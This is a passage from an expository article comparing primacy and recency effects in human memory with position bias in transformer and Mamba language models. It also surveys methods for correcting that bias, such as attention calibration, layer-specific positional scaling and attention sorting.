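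This work also suggests why primacy can be useful when every word matters equally. In the memory model, recalling a word helps more reliably with the words that came after it than with those before it. The best strategy is therefore to start with the first word and work forwards. The network learned to do this when Salvatore and Zhang rewarded it for correct recalls. Early in training it also showed recency, as most people do, but this faded as its performance improved.

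Only the best human participants follow that strategy closely. In *Common Modality Effects in Immediate Free Recall and Immediate Serial Recall*, people usually started with the first word only when the list had seven words or fewer, while the transformers that learned only free recall did so on lists of 64.

In 1989, John Anderson and Robert Milson used rational analysis to propose that people remember recent information better because they are more likely to need it again. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang cite evidence that human forgetting follows the pattern in which items recur in news articles, emails and social media posts. This account concerns the purpose of recency, not its mechanism, so it can be true alongside any of the other accounts.

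### Do models and people share a cause or a purpose?

Rehearsal and causal masking both give early items extra processing. A person repeats the first words while later ones arrive, and a transformer carries the first tokens forward in the mixtures at later positions. But different conditions strengthen the two effects. Slower presentation gives people more time to rehearse and increases primacy, while a transformer's bias towards the beginning grows with the number of layers. Brodie and Murdock's analysis suggests that human primacy may also be a hidden form of recency, because people may repeat early words near the end of the list. The first token in a transformer gains influence from its many routes to the last position, without having to be repeated near the end.

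The shared-purpose explanation has better support, at least for recency. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang changed what the training tasks required, and the curve changed with it. This evidence is stronger than any we have for people, because nobody can raise a person in a world where they need old information more often than new. But a shared purpose can't explain the bias that Chowdhury found in untrained networks, and it would apply to ordinary language models only if their training text also favoured recent information.

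The argument for primacy is harder to apply to models. Starting at the beginning is a good strategy for someone who has to recall a whole list. A model that answers one question about a long document doesn't have to reproduce the whole document, so the strategy doesn't explain why it would retrieve information from the first page better than from the tenth. In that case, causal masking and the training text are more likely explanations.

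The curve alone is weak evidence of any deeper similarity, since Mamba and transformers produce it through different mechanisms (fading channels and attention, respectively), and some models don't produce it at all. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), models made several human-like errors when recognising items from a list, but their recall was nearly perfect, and the effect of position was a key difference from people.

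### Correcting the bias

Some remedies adjust a model after training. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a 2024 method that measures how much attention each position attracts regardless of its content. The method moves a dummy passage through, say, 20 positions and runs the model once for each. It then subtracts the attention the dummy received at each position from the attention the real passage receives there. Suppose the first passage receives 0.30 and a middle one 0.20, while the dummy received 0.25 and 0.05 in the same places. The corrected values are 0.05 and 0.15, so the middle passage now ranks higher. According to Chowdhury, the method significantly improved models' use of the middle, but the extra runs make it slow.

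*Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) presents a faster method, which rescales the positional encoding by a different factor in each layer. An automatic search finds the factors from a few hundred examples, and the model then needs only one run per answer. The method consistently improved performance on long texts and ran up to 2.4 times as fast as one earlier remedy. Chowdhury argues that such changes don't address the underlying cause, because the U-shape is present without any positional encoding. That is true of untrained networks, but Herasimchyk and colleagues found that positional encodings contribute to recency in trained ones, so adjusting them can still help.

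Another approach, attention sorting, moves the documents that receive the most attention to the end of the prompt, close to the answer, and usually repeats this several times. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reports that correcting for position bias is not enough to make a single round of sorting work.

Retraining could address the bias more directly. Chowdhury proposes using more examples with important facts in the middle, or penalising errors there more heavily, but has not tested either. Better data may not remove the bias completely, because the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained favoured the beginning even when the answers were spread evenly over all positions. Huan and Yuan tried adding penalties for uneven influence in small simulations. Each penalty controlled its target quantity, but some did not reliably strengthen the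 middle relative to the ends.

How much a correction helps should also depend on the task. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang expect the largest gains when a model needs information from the whole text. If the answer nearly always lies in the last few sentences, as in the running span task, reducing the model's bias toward the beginning may help little.
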